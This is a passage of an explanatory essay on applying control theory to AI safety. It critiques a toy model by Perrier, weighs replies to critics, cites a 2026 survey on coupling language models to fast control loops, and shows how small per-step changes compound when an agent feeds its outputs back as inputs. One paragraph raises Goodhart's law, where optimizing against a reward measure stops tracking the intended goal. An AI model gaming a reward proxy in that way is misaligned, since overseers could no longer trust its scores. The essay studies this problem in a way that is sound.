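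The toy model connects the training loop to a measurement, but it has no deployment loop. The score depends only on the current weights and noise, so nothing the model does changes what it observes next. The theory also assumes that someone knows c, which for a real language model would mean knowing how every weight affects safety.

A single score also gives very little information about many weights. If the score is the sum of two weights, then weights of 3 and −3 give the same score as 0 and 0. If noise pushes the weights in every direction, the filter's uncertainty about combinations of weights that don't affect the score grows without limit, so the steady solution that Perrier describes does not exist for more than one weight. More scores would help, and Perrier presents the model only as an illustration, but it still shows how much someone has to know before the mathematics guarantees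 anything.

Some critics of Perrier's wider proposal say that language models are too complex for control theory. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control exist to deal with uncertainty, and that even approximate models can provide safety bounds. Others cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Perrier replies that this problem affects every method based on optimization, and that robust control can prepare for the worst case. This second reply is only partly convincing, because robust control usually needs a limit on how large the error can be. An engineer can allow for a thermometer that may be off by one degree, but it is unclear what the corresponding limit would be for a reward model.

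Perrier's formalism also keeps the loops separate, with training, outputs, rewards and governance in different layers of the stack. Perrier says the choice of formalism depends heavily on context, and warns that a formal guarantee about safe outputs must account for both randomness in the outputs and the error that training leaves in the weights. A guarantee that covers only the randomness would not carry over from one layer to the other.

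Other control engineers also distinguish systems by speed and role. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that the more tightly a language model is coupled to a fast control loop, the weaker the guarantees engineers can offer. Language models take seconds to minutes to respond, which is too slow for feedback that must arrive within milliseconds. A model that divides a job into tasks for ordinary controllers therefore allows stronger guarantees than one that issues control commands itself.

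A shared vocabulary can make it easier to attribute one loop's properties to another. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe research in which a network is "stable" if a small change in its input can cause only a limited change in its output, which makes it robust to noisy inputs. A network that enlarges a small change by a factor of at most 1.1 in one pass is stable in this sense. But if an agent uses each output as its next input, the same change can grow to 117 times its original size after 50 passes, and an analysis of a single pass would not reveal this.
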